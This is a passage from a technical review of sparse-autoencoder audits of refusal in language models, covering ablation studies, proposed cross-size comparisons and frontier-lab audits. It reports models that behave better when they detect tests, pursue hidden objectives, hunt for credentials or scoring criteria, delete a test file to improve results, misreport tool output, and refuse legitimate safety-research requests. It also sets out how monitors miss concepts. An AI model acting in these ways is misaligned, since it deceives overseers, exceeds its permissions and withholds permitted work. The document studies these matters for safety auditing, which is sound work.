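| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 35% |

Ablation affected the 2B model more than the 9B model according to Llama Guard, but hardly affected the 2B model according to HarmBench. After ablation, Gemma-2-2B scored 44–50 percentage points lower on maths problems than after equally large changes along the refusal direction. The ablation had evidently damaged the model, and Llama Guard had counted many of the resulting answers as unsafe. A study of only the 2B model that used only Llama Guard would have greatly overestimated what the model's latents control.

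The result for the 27B model suggests that refusal latents still have causal effects at this size, and perhaps cleaner ones, since random latents produced harmful compliance in only 2% of cases and 98% of the answers remained coherent. But Luo and colleagues ran this model in 4-bit precision, and it solved only 12% of the maths problems even without ablation, compared with about 70% for the 9B model. They also used three samples of requests for it instead of six, so the steep rise from 9B to 27B could have several causes. The requests for the 2B model also came from a different source than those for the 9B model.

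Their study also shows why auditors who match latents by their effects have to match sets of them. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the top-ranked latents one at a time raised harmful compliance by less than 0.2 percentage points on average, so an auditor matching them individually would have almost no effect to compare.

### Why two models can't isolate size

Much of the work on refusal latents compares Gemma-2-2B with Llama-3.1-8B. Llama has about three times as many parameters, but differences in the results are hard to attribute to size because almost everything else differs too. Different companies trained the models, on different text and with different safety training. Google trained the Gemma dictionaries on its own data, while another group trained the Llama dictionaries on SlimPajama, a public collection, according to the comparison by He and colleagues. Researchers often search the two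 models differently as well. For example, Prakash and colleagues considered up to 200 latents per layer in Gemma but only 10 in Llama.

Two models can't separate this many possible causes. A third from yet another family would add another set of differences.

Loading the dictionaries incorrectly can create a false difference between models. Luo and colleagues found that a standard software library did not automatically apply the scaling and thresholds that the Llama dictionaries require. Without them, the latents' activity was meaningless. An auditor who missed this might conclude that Llama has no refusal latents.

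Dictionary suites also differ in how they handle unusual activations, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* documents. The Gemma and Llama suites leave out tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Qwen-Scope instead leaves out activations above a size cutoff that the Qwen team has not published. This difference matters for refusal if latents on the excluded tokens affect how readily the model refuses.

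Counts of latents have the same problem. *ScopeSAE* (2026) used one training recipe on four models and found 433 interpretable latents in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 14,022 in Llama-3.1-8B, or 32 times as many latents for 16 times as many parameters. The paper concludes that larger models contain more separable factors. This is plausible, but its smallest and largest models come from different families, which may explain some of the difference.

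Safety training may affect refusal more than model size does. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour in Llama and Qwen models differed less within each family than between the two, even across several generations and sizes. The statistical tests were inconclusive (p = 0.07 and 0.14) because there were few generations to compare.

Behaviour can change with size within one model family. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe answers in Gemma 3 was 6.2% for the 1B model, 8.6% for 4B, 15.6% for 12B and 14.5% for 27B. The larger models often gave an ethical disclaimer and then answered anyway. A search that starts from refused requests would therefore start from different requests at each size, and a disclaimer latent might look like a refusal latent in the 27B model.

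### A comparison that could isolate size

A better test would use several sizes from one family and keep the rest of the audit as constant as possible. The Gemma 3 chat models are the obvious choice. McDougall and colleagues trained their dictionaries with the same method, the same widths and the same targets for L0, at the same four relative depths in every size. An auditor could proceed as follows:

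1. Collect harmful requests that every size refuses and harmless ones that every size answers, and set half of each aside. Add a separate sample of what each model refuses, since the common set will contain mostly blatant cases.
2. Check that each dictionary rebuilds its model's refusal direction about equally well.
3. Run the same search on the same four relative depths, with the same number of candidate latents and forward passes.
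4. Repeat it with dictionaries from several seeds and with random latents.
5. Ablate the resulting lists on the requests set aside, and measure how many refusals stop, how many latents this takes and how much general ability the model loses.

The second step needs few requests. Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions from random samples of 32 requests per class, and these had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the direction from the full set.

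Dictionaries for models of different sizes can't match in both total width and latents per dimension. With 262,144 latents, a dictionary has 228 latents per dimension in the 1B model but only 49 in the 27B model. The auditor could therefore make a second comparison with about the same number per dimension, using the 65,536-latent dictionary for the 1B model, which has 57. If the share of refusals that the latents explain falls from 1B to 27B when width is fixed, but stays level when the number per dimension is fixed, the dictionary was too narrow for the larger model. If the share falls in both comparisons, something about the larger model itself probably makes it harder to audit.

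Several seeds per model are needed to tell whether a difference between sizes is real. Suppose the share of refusals explained varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With one seed per model, the difference between two sizes has a standard error of 7 points, so it would have to be about 14 points to be convincing. Five seeds per model reduce the standard error to 3 points.

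The amount of computation is manageable. The block search that Prakash and colleagues used takes 1,680 forward passes per request if one run serves all thresholds. For 1,000 requests of 100 tokens, running it on all five Gemma 3 models would take about 10 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier, or about 50 with five seeds. The true figure is probably several times higher, and judging full answers would add to it. Training extra dictionaries would likely take more compute than the search.

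Gemma Scope 2 already has most of what this design needs, for models of up to 27 billion parameters. It includes dictionaries trained with additional seeds, but only for one combination of width and L0 per dictionary type. These are enough for the comparison at fixed width, but the auditor would have to train more for the comparison at a fixed number of features per dimension. The chat dictionaries also start from the finished base dictionaries, so retraining only the chat stage would not fully test stability.

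*Qwen-Scope* is less suitable because only its 27B dictionaries come from a chat model. It covers Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters at a consistent number of latents per dimension, but if refusal latents were easier to find in the 27B model, the reason could be its size or the chat training. An auditor could use the chat dictionaries that He and colleagues trained for Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B to check whether a trend in Gemma also appears in Qwen, though over a much smaller range of model sizes.

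Even the Gemma comparison would not perfectly isolate the effect of size. Developers may train different sizes on different amounts of text, and the models behave differently, as the unsafe answers show. But the comparison would remove the differences in company, dictionary and search that make the current comparisons so hard to interpret.

### What to expect above 27 billion parameters

Nobody can run this comparison on much larger models with public dictionaries, so auditors have to extrapolate. There is good reason to expect some of the findings to hold, since developers train most language models on similar text and many use similar methods to teach refusal. According to a popular conjecture, the platonic representation hypothesis, models also converge on similar representations as they improve. Armstrong and colleagues found some support for this. On an index where 1 means two sets of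 activations have the same shape, their models averaged 0.84 at middle depth, while mismatched activations scored 0.01. Refusal directions also carried over between models with 1 and 70 billion parameters.

But the same team found that a map fitted on one subject usually failed on others, and they describe convergence as agreement within the regions a map was fitted on. This is a problem for audits, which are meant to find behaviour that doesn't appear on ordinary text. Agreement on common refusals is weak evidence about a rare mechanism in the larger model, and a dictionary transferred from a smaller model can't represent anything in the larger model's additional dimensions.

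Labels may also become less reliable in larger models. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested an automated labelling method on three layers of Gemma-2-27B. Label quality varied much more between layers than in the 9B model, with a marked dip in the middle. The paper suggests that larger models may divide features more finely or use different activation scales, but it doesn't test either explanation. With only three layers tested, the variation could also be specific to those layers.

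Models that reason before answering pose a different difficulty. Most of the studies of refusal measure activations at the end of the request, just before the answer begins. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before its answer, and whether it refuses may be determined partway through them. A latent that is active at the end of the request might then trigger reasoning about harm without determining whether the model refuses. The auditor would have to search the reasoning too, which adds more tokens to examine and makes requests harder to compare, because the reasoning varies each time.

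Mixture-of-experts models route each token to a subset of experts. An SAE on the residual stream works the same way as in a dense model, and the detectors of Chen, Kur and colleagues did about as well on the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20B as on dense models with 8 billion parameters. Causal tests may be harder, because ablating a latent can change which experts process a token, so its effect could depend on small differences between requests. Gradient-based attribution could miss such a change entirely, because a gradient only reflects what happens while the same experts remain active.

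Qwen-Scope offers a way to test this. Qwen3.5-2B is dense and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, but both have a hidden size of 2,048 and a dictionary of about 32,000 latents with an L0 of 50. They also use similar numbers of parameters per token, about 2 billion and 3 billion. Both dictionaries were trained on base models, so the auditor would first have to check that they can reconstruct the refusal directions of the chat versions. If they can, running the same search on both models would show whether attribution predicts ablation effects less accurately in the mixture-of-experts model.

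## What feature audits of frontier models have done

Public dictionaries become scarce above 27 billion parameters, but AI companies can train their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used SAEs to investigate their production models, so the method doesn't simply stop working at tens of billions of parameters. It is unclear how far beyond that it works, because neither company has published the sizes of those models. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 news article, lists parameter count and architecture among the details that Anthropic did not disclose about the newer Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

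These audits also relied mainly on an SAE for one layer. They are evidence that a single SAE can be useful on a very large model, but they don't test whether a full set would be.

### A planted objective

An audit is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. They first taught the model about flaws in reward models, the automated graders used in RLHF, and trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model then did whatever it believed these graders would score highly, including things the training had never rewarded.

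Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included SAEs. The fourth team could only prompt the model and failed. This is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence that SAEs help, because the successful teams could also search the training data. The exercise did not concern refusal.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

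A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. While training Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic noticed that the model said more and more often that it seemed to be in a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes an attempt to find out whether this awareness also affected the model when it didn't mention being tested.

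The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through post-training. After checking that the SAE worked about as well on other snapshots, they compared an early snapshot with the final model. Several of the latents whose activity had grown most on tests of misbehaviour responded to fake, fictional or machine-generated text. Hardly any latents had changed in activity on ordinary documents.

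The team then inhibited 14 directions separately by pushing the model's activations the opposite way. Ten of the directions came from latents, and the other four were contrastive vectors, which the team computed by subtracting the activations on one short prompt from those on a contrasting one. The table shows the results for three sets of scenarios meant to elicit misbehavior.

| Scenarios | Model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, no intervention | Misaligned actions, most effective inhibition | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
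|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The team also inhibited ten random latents on the synthetic scenarios, and none produced a misaligned action, so the rate of 8 in 100 is hard to explain as general damage to the model. The effects on research sabotage are much less certain because they amount to one or a few prompts out of 50.

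The audit therefore gave Anthropic reason to think that its tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was. It is also somewhat relevant to refusal, because the inhibited model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. On the synthetic scenarios, the latent with the second-largest increase had a label about refusal and cautious language, but it wasn't among the ten the team inhibited. Anthropic acknowledges that the chosen directions might combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, in which case inhibiting them would weaken both.

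Anthropic repeated the inhibition experiment on two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, using only contrastive vectors. Both became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

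### Mistaken refusals in Claude Opus 4.6

The clearest case involving refusal began when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, told Anthropic that two Claude 4.5 models refused some requests for help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem with a set of reasonable coding requests. The Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, refused 14%.

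In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic examines one representative refusal. A user asked for a tool to make test prompts look more realistic, so that models couldn't recognise them as tests. Latents for harmful requests and for illegal and deceptive behaviour were active on the user's text, before the model began its answer. Anthropic concluded that the model refused because it took the request to be harmful.

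They also used latents to check the model's explanation. The model had written that the tool would undermine safety tests, which made little sense because the tool was meant to improve them. The researchers looked for latents for concealment or false excuses at that point in the answer and found none beyond those already active on the request. The explanation was therefore probably a sincere mistake, although the dictionary may have lacked the relevant latent. An activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in words, also associated the request with harm and deception.

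All of this is evidence that the harm latents were present, but Anthropic reports no test in which it ablated them to see whether the model would then help. Such a test would have been simple for a refusal audit, because the candidate latents were already known and the requests were harmless.

Another investigation of the same model shows why the test matters. Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the output of a tool. In one case, the tool returned 492, the correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. The researchers first suspected a deliberate lie because latents related to deception were active. They then built an attribution graph, a map of how latents influence each other and the output. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and this earlier result had outweighed the tool's. The deception latents were active on the words after the answer,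 too late to have caused it.

Anthropic lists its interpretability evidence under the heading "Exploratory interpretability investigations" in its sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6.

### A latent that both promotes and prevents

For Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April 2026, Anthropic also changed the strength of a latent that affects refusal. In one session, this latent, which represents unsafe and risky code, was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. When the researchers weakened the latent, the model searched for credentials less often and pursued the task by ordinary means. The search also became rarer when they strengthened the latent, because the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused.

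In some other settings, steering the latent moderately made the bad action more common, while steering it more strongly led to refusal. Anthropic attributes this to the latent representing both the idea of a transgression and disapproval of it. On this account, lower strengths make the idea more prominent and the model more likely to act on it, while at higher strengths the disapproval has the greater effect.

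An auditor who used only attribution would miss this reversal. Suppose that pushing the latent by an amount $\lambda$ changes the probability of the bad action by

$$\Delta p = 0.4\lambda - \lambda^2.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the probability rises by 0.03, and at $\lambda = 0.6$ it falls by 0.12. The gradient at zero is 0.4, so attribution would predict a rise of 0.24 at $\lambda = 0.6$. The auditor has to test several strengths in both directions to find out what such a latent does.

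Anthropic ran these analyses on various early versions of Mythos Preview and also found that the causal effects of individual latents often changed during post-training. This is a serious problem for audits, because a result from one snapshot may not hold for the released model.

### Searching transcripts for trouble

Anthropic also used latents to search for unnoticed problems. Its researchers used pairs of contrasting texts to pick latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. They sampled transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview and flagged those in which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was merely reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

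The filtering is necessary because if 50 latents vary independently and each exceeds its threshold in 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 39% of those transcripts will exceed at least one threshold. The search also found real problems. In one episode, a latent for strategic manipulation was active while the model looked through the file system for the criteria used to score its work. In another, a latent for guilt was active while the model emptied files because it had no tool for deleting them. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but it did not train the model on the latents' activity.

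This kind of monitoring can miss anything the dictionary has no latent for. In one transcript, Mythos Preview deleted a test file to make its results look better. The activation verbalizer, a newer version of the activation oracle, produced descriptions that mentioned a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens. The researchers found no latent for awareness of a grader and suspect the SAE was too small to learn one. So a failed search for a latent isn't evidence that the model lacks the concept, even when a frontier laboratory searches its own dictionary.

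### Persona latents in GPT-4o

OpenAI's best-known audit concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in GPT-4o by training it on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They then looked for the cause using an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer.

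The researchers compared each latent's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after the fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most. They then amplified each of these in the original GPT-4o and had another model grade the answers. This left ten latents that strongly produced misalignment with at most 10% of answers incoherent. Suppressing the same latents in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

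With one answer per prompt, testing the 1,000 shortlisted latents takes 44,000 answers, while testing the whole dictionary would take about 92 million. The strongest latent represented a "toxic persona". Its activity distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study, and sometimes revealed a problem before it showed in the sampled answers.

Loss of refusal alone doesn't explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. They also trained their SAE on pretraining text, so it may lack a good refusal latent, as the web-text SAE of Kissane and colleagues did.

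OpenAI's follow-up study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the latents whose activity fell most. Several were related to a helpful assistant persona and had a causal effect on aligned behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a similar comparison across several models, in which refusal latents were among those whose activity fell. This suggests that training on narrow bad behaviour can weaken refusal as a side effect. However, the researchers sorted the latents by their labels, and most of those that changed were unrelated to alignment.

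### Attribution over whole answers

Comparing two models works only if the auditor has a version without the problem. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore developed a method that needs only one model. They sample two answers to the same prompt, $C$ with the bad behaviour and $C'$ without it, and score each latent by

$$\delta_i(C) - \delta_i(C'), \qquad \delta_i(C) = -\,\text{mean}_t\left[(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)\right].$$

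Here $a_t$ is the activation on token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the latent's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the model's loss on the whole answer. A latent scores highly if it was unusually active on the prompt and made the bad answer more likely relative to the good one.

They tried this on two unnamed misaligned models. One gave malicious answers after training on false health information, and the other endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first and 148 for the second. Steering changed the behaviour for more of the top 100 latents ranked by attribution than of the top 100 ranked by difference in activity. The same latent ranked first in both cases. It responded to heated political argument, and amplifying it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsement by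 40%.

Neither case was about refusal, but the method could solve two problems in refusal audits. It uses the probability of a whole answer, so the auditor doesn't have to choose an opening word such as "I". It also needs both a refusal and a compliant answer to the same prompt, which limits it to requests the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with. A linear estimate is less likely to fail on those requests. But the method can't be used on requests the model always refuses, so it would miss the causes of the firmest refusals.

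### Turn-averaged SAEs for long conversations

Audits of agents involve long transcripts, and an ordinary SAE produces a separate list of active latents for every token. With an L0 of 128, a transcript of 20,000 tokens has 2.56 million latent activations, many of them about punctuation or particular words. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, proposed training the SAE on the average activation over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the model:

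$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t.$$

If the 20,000 tokens formed 40 turns, the auditor would have 5,120 activations to read. Averaging also removes details that vary from word to word but keeps a subject or tone that persists through the turn.

The test used Qwen2.5-7B and an SAE with 32,768 latents. Training the SAE on 1.58 million turn averages took about six GPU-hours, though the model still had to process all 266 million tokens to produce those averages. The table shows reconstruction error as a share of the activation's squared length, so an SAE that always returned zero would score 1.

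| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The first two rows show that an auditor can't use one kind of SAE for the other's task. The nested version has a single dictionary in which half of the latents must reconstruct the turn average on their own, while the full set reconstructs single tokens. It does each task nearly as well as the SAE specialised for it.

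Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose turn-averaged latents over ordinary ones as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents, compared with 95% with ordinary ones, which often correspond to specific words. In one example, the model answered a number puzzle incorrectly. The turn-averaged latents indicated that the answer was wrong, while the most active ordinary latents were only about digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged latents still gave good descriptions of turns of roughly 25,000 tokens, 150 times the average length in training.

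For refusal, averaging over a turn would work better on the model's answers than on users' requests, because a refusal usually affects the whole answer and so should show up in the average. In requests, Yeo and colleagues found that refusal latents are most active at the end. A latent with a strength of 5 on only the last of 168 tokens, the average turn length in this data, would add just 0.03 to the average. An auditor could use turn averages to find the relevant parts of a long transcript, then use ordinary latents to look for causes. Nobody has published a test of turn-averaged SAEs on a frontier model.

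### Explaining a behaviour is easier than listing its causes

Most of these audits started from a behaviour that somebody already found suspicious. The researchers had examples of the behaviour, often with comparison cases that lacked it, and needed only a few latents that explained the difference. One good explanation was enough, even if there were others. An auditor who wants to find every cause of refusal has to keep searching after each success, with no clear point at which to stop.

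Comparing two versions of a model also misses whatever they share, so a refusal mechanism that fine-tuning leaves intact won't appear on a list of the latents that changed. A company could use this to look for causes of refusal by comparing its normal model with a helpful-only version on the same harmful requests. Latents that differ would be good candidates, and the company could test them in both models. OpenAI had such a pair for GPT-4o, but Wang and colleagues used it to study misalignment.

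Anthropic's search of training transcripts is a partial exception, since it did not begin with a known incident. But the researchers chose most of the concepts in advance, so the search was largely limited to problems they had thought of.

None of these audits measured what share of a model's refusals its latents explain. The evidence about refusal consists of one case where Anthropic observed latents without changing them, one where steering a latent caused refusals, and some latents with refusal-related labels whose activity rose or fell during training. The limit at tens of billions of parameters therefore applies to systematic searches like those Prakash and colleagues ran on models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, but not to explaining particular incidents.

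Outside researchers have done little to fill this gap with open models. McKenzie and colleagues' ablation test on Llama 3.3 70B did not concern refusal, and the largest open model in the studies of refusal latents is Gemma-2-27B.

### Who can do such an audit

An auditor needs the model's activations, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on them, and a way to change the activations while the model runs. Anyone with enough computing power can get all three for an open model with a public SAE. For Claude and GPT models, only Anthropic and OpenAI have them. Outsiders can notice strange refusals by reading the model's answers, as the UK AI Security Institute did, but they can't check Anthropic's account of which latents were active.

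Companies have begun to give some outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

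It isn't clear whether either arrangement covers activations and private dictionaries. Access like an employee's might include them, and the choice of Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, suggests that OpenAI may allow some work on internals. Reports of more ordinary external testing don't resolve the question. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment, but METR could have reached those findings without examining any latents.

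A company could allow an outside feature audit without handing over its model's weights. The auditor would choose the requests, the latents and the random controls, and the company would run the interventions and return the model's answers.

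## Whether cheaper methods do the job better

Instead of SAE features, an auditor could use a linear probe, a refusal direction or a well-chosen prompt, each of which needs only seconds of computation. Two newer kinds of tool, which describe activations in words or read the model's own neurons, also work without an SAE dictionary. How SAEs compare with these methods depends on the task. In detection, the auditor checks for a known property, such as harmful intent. In steering, the auditor changes the model's behaviour. In discovery, the auditor looks for something nobody has described yet.

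### Detecting harmful requests

Researchers had good reason to expect SAEs to help with detection. A linear probe can use any pattern that separates its training examples, including accidental ones such as the length of the request, and may then fail on a new kind of request. A probe limited to a few readable latents can use fewer of these accidental patterns.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect harmful intent and tested them on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Linear probes on the model's full activations were nearly perfect even on these prompts. A probe on a single sparse autoencoder latent couldn't fit the training examples well. A probe on about 20 latents fit them well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the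 unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, and these too did worse on unfamiliar prompts. So part of the problem was that the SAE had thrown away useful information. If a probe has direction $w$, its score on the reconstruction is

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot x - w \cdot (x - \hat{x}),$$

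so it loses whatever part of the reconstruction error lies along $w$. In the toy example from the first section, the activation was (4, 3.5) and the SAE returned (4.24, 3.18). A probe with direction (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0.4 on the activation and exactly 0 on the reconstruction.

Harmful intent is only one concept, but a broader study came to a similar conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 classification datasets. They concentrated on conditions that ought to favour SAEs: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets, as one would expect of any method with that many chances. The researchers therefore tested whether someone who tries several ordinary classifiers and keeps the best would gain by adding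 SAE probes to the set, and found no consistent gain. This comparison is the right one for auditors because they can also try several methods.

Some results are more favourable to latents. Yeo and colleagues' refusal latents predicted refusals of disguised requests better than the full activations did, although they were worse at recognising harm. Chen, Kur and colleagues' detectors came within 0.08 of a linear probe in five of six models. That is respectable for a method that learns only from safe requests, but an auditor with a few hundred labelled requests would still choose the probe.

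Companies that build monitors seem to agree. Goodfire has trained several of the largest public SAEs, but its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for catching reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The company says the probes are efficient enough to run in real time at scale.

### Steering refusal

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of steering methods. It took 500 concepts from the labels of public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested each method on detecting a concept in text and on making the model write about it. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 separately on whether the concept was present, whether the answer followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one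 gives a zero overall. The table shows averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (2 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

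SAEs did badly at both detection and steering when latents were chosen by their labels. Using labelled examples to choose them brought the detection score close to the best but did not improve steering. This fits the earlier evidence that what activates a latent is a poor guide to what it does. Linear probes have the same problem in a more extreme form, since they were among the best at detection and the worst at steering. Arad and colleagues reported that choosing latents by their effect on the output improves steering two- to threefold, which makes SAEs competitive with some trained methods. An auditor who measures a latent's effects before trusting it would therefore get better results than those in the table.

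AxBench did not test refusal, but *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien et al., 2024) did, using Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Amplifying refusal latents made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, including ones spread over several turns, but lowered its scores on general benchmarks unrelated to safety. As a defence, the added resistance does not justify this loss. For an auditor, the side effect matters because it suggests that the latents do more than control refusal.

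*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (February 2026) reports better trade-offs. Its method compares activations on the same harmful request with and without jailbreak text, uses a statistical test to choose the latents that differ, and shifts them back towards their normal values. Tested on twelve kinds of attack, this beat the equivalent shift on full activations in all four models, most clearly on attacks not used to choose the latents. The two studies are compatible, because O'Brien and colleagues increased refusal everywhere, while the later method reverses a measured change and so should interfere less with ordinary requests.

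However, a defence's success doesn't show that its latents explain refusal. For an auditor who wants to test what causes refusal, the refusal direction is still the tool that takes the fewest resources, and erasing it did far less damage to Llama-3.1-8B than ablating Prakash and colleagues' latents.

### Natural language autoencoders

Probes and refusal directions can't help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Until recently, SAEs were the main tool for such an auditor. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same purpose, but describes an activation in a few short paragraphs instead of a list of latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method at Anthropic. The activation verbalizer from the Claude Mythos Preview audit is one half of an NLA.

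An NLA consists of two copies of the language model. The verbalizer $AV$ reads an activation $h$ and writes a description. The reconstructor $AR$, which needs only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(AV(h)) \rVert_2^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through words, and gets a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. Both are first trained on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of many short texts. Without this step, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as their reconstruction scores kept improving.

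The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance. The formula doesn't require the descriptions to mean what they appear to mean, so the team checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the explained variance only slightly, which is good evidence that the NLAs rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

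The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the line mentioned rabbits. They changed the animal to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and steered the model along the difference between the two. About half the time, the model then completed the rhyme according to the edited plan. This is a causal test, like ablating a latent, but a rather unreliable one.

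The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. The rate of these errors stayed roughly flat during training. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, an NLA named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about general themes were correct more often than specific details, and so were statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens. But the team could check only statements about the text. An auditor studying a refusal would want to know why the model declined, and there is no text to check that against.

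A verbalizer is also a full language model, so its description of an activation may include things the activation doesn't contain. Given an activation from a request about explosives, it could report that the model is about to refuse simply because models usually refuse such requests. SAEs and linear probes do much simpler calculations, so they have less capacity for this error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the opposite worry, that a model with a hidden trigger may fail to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

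### Looking for a planted behaviour

The fairest test of a discovery tool is whether it helps someone find a behaviour that somebody else planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the secret objective from Anthropic's earlier auditing game. The model's training text included documents about an invented academic paper that listed 52 preferences of reward models, such as one for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

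An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. The researchers gave the agent different combinations of tools, including conversation with the model, a search of the training data, an SAE and an NLA. They trained the SAE and the NLA on the same layer, using only general text and none of the invented documents.

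NLAs raised the win rate both for agents with no training data and for agents with all of it. SAEs did not reliably raise it in any combination. They led the agent to individual quirks, such as the chocolate, but had no clear latent for bias in reward models. The SAEs probably fell short because of the text they were trained on. In earlier work that the team cites, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, including the invented documents.

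The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the planted knowledge. The advantage is fair, since an auditor of a real model could do the same, but it means that the NLA was not finding everything in the activations alone. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific quirks but never their common cause.

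According to Noqta, agents with NLAs found the hidden motivation in only 12–15% of runs, and the baselines found it in under 3%. A plain text search sometimes did better. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model", found the invented paper almost at once, and gained nothing from an NLA.

*AuditBench* (2026) suggests that simple tools also work well on models with 70 billion parameters. It planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and measured how often an agent found them. Tools that read activations helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that had another model write varied prompts for the target. An auditor of refusal could begin the same way, by generating many unusual requests and looking for refusals that make no sense.

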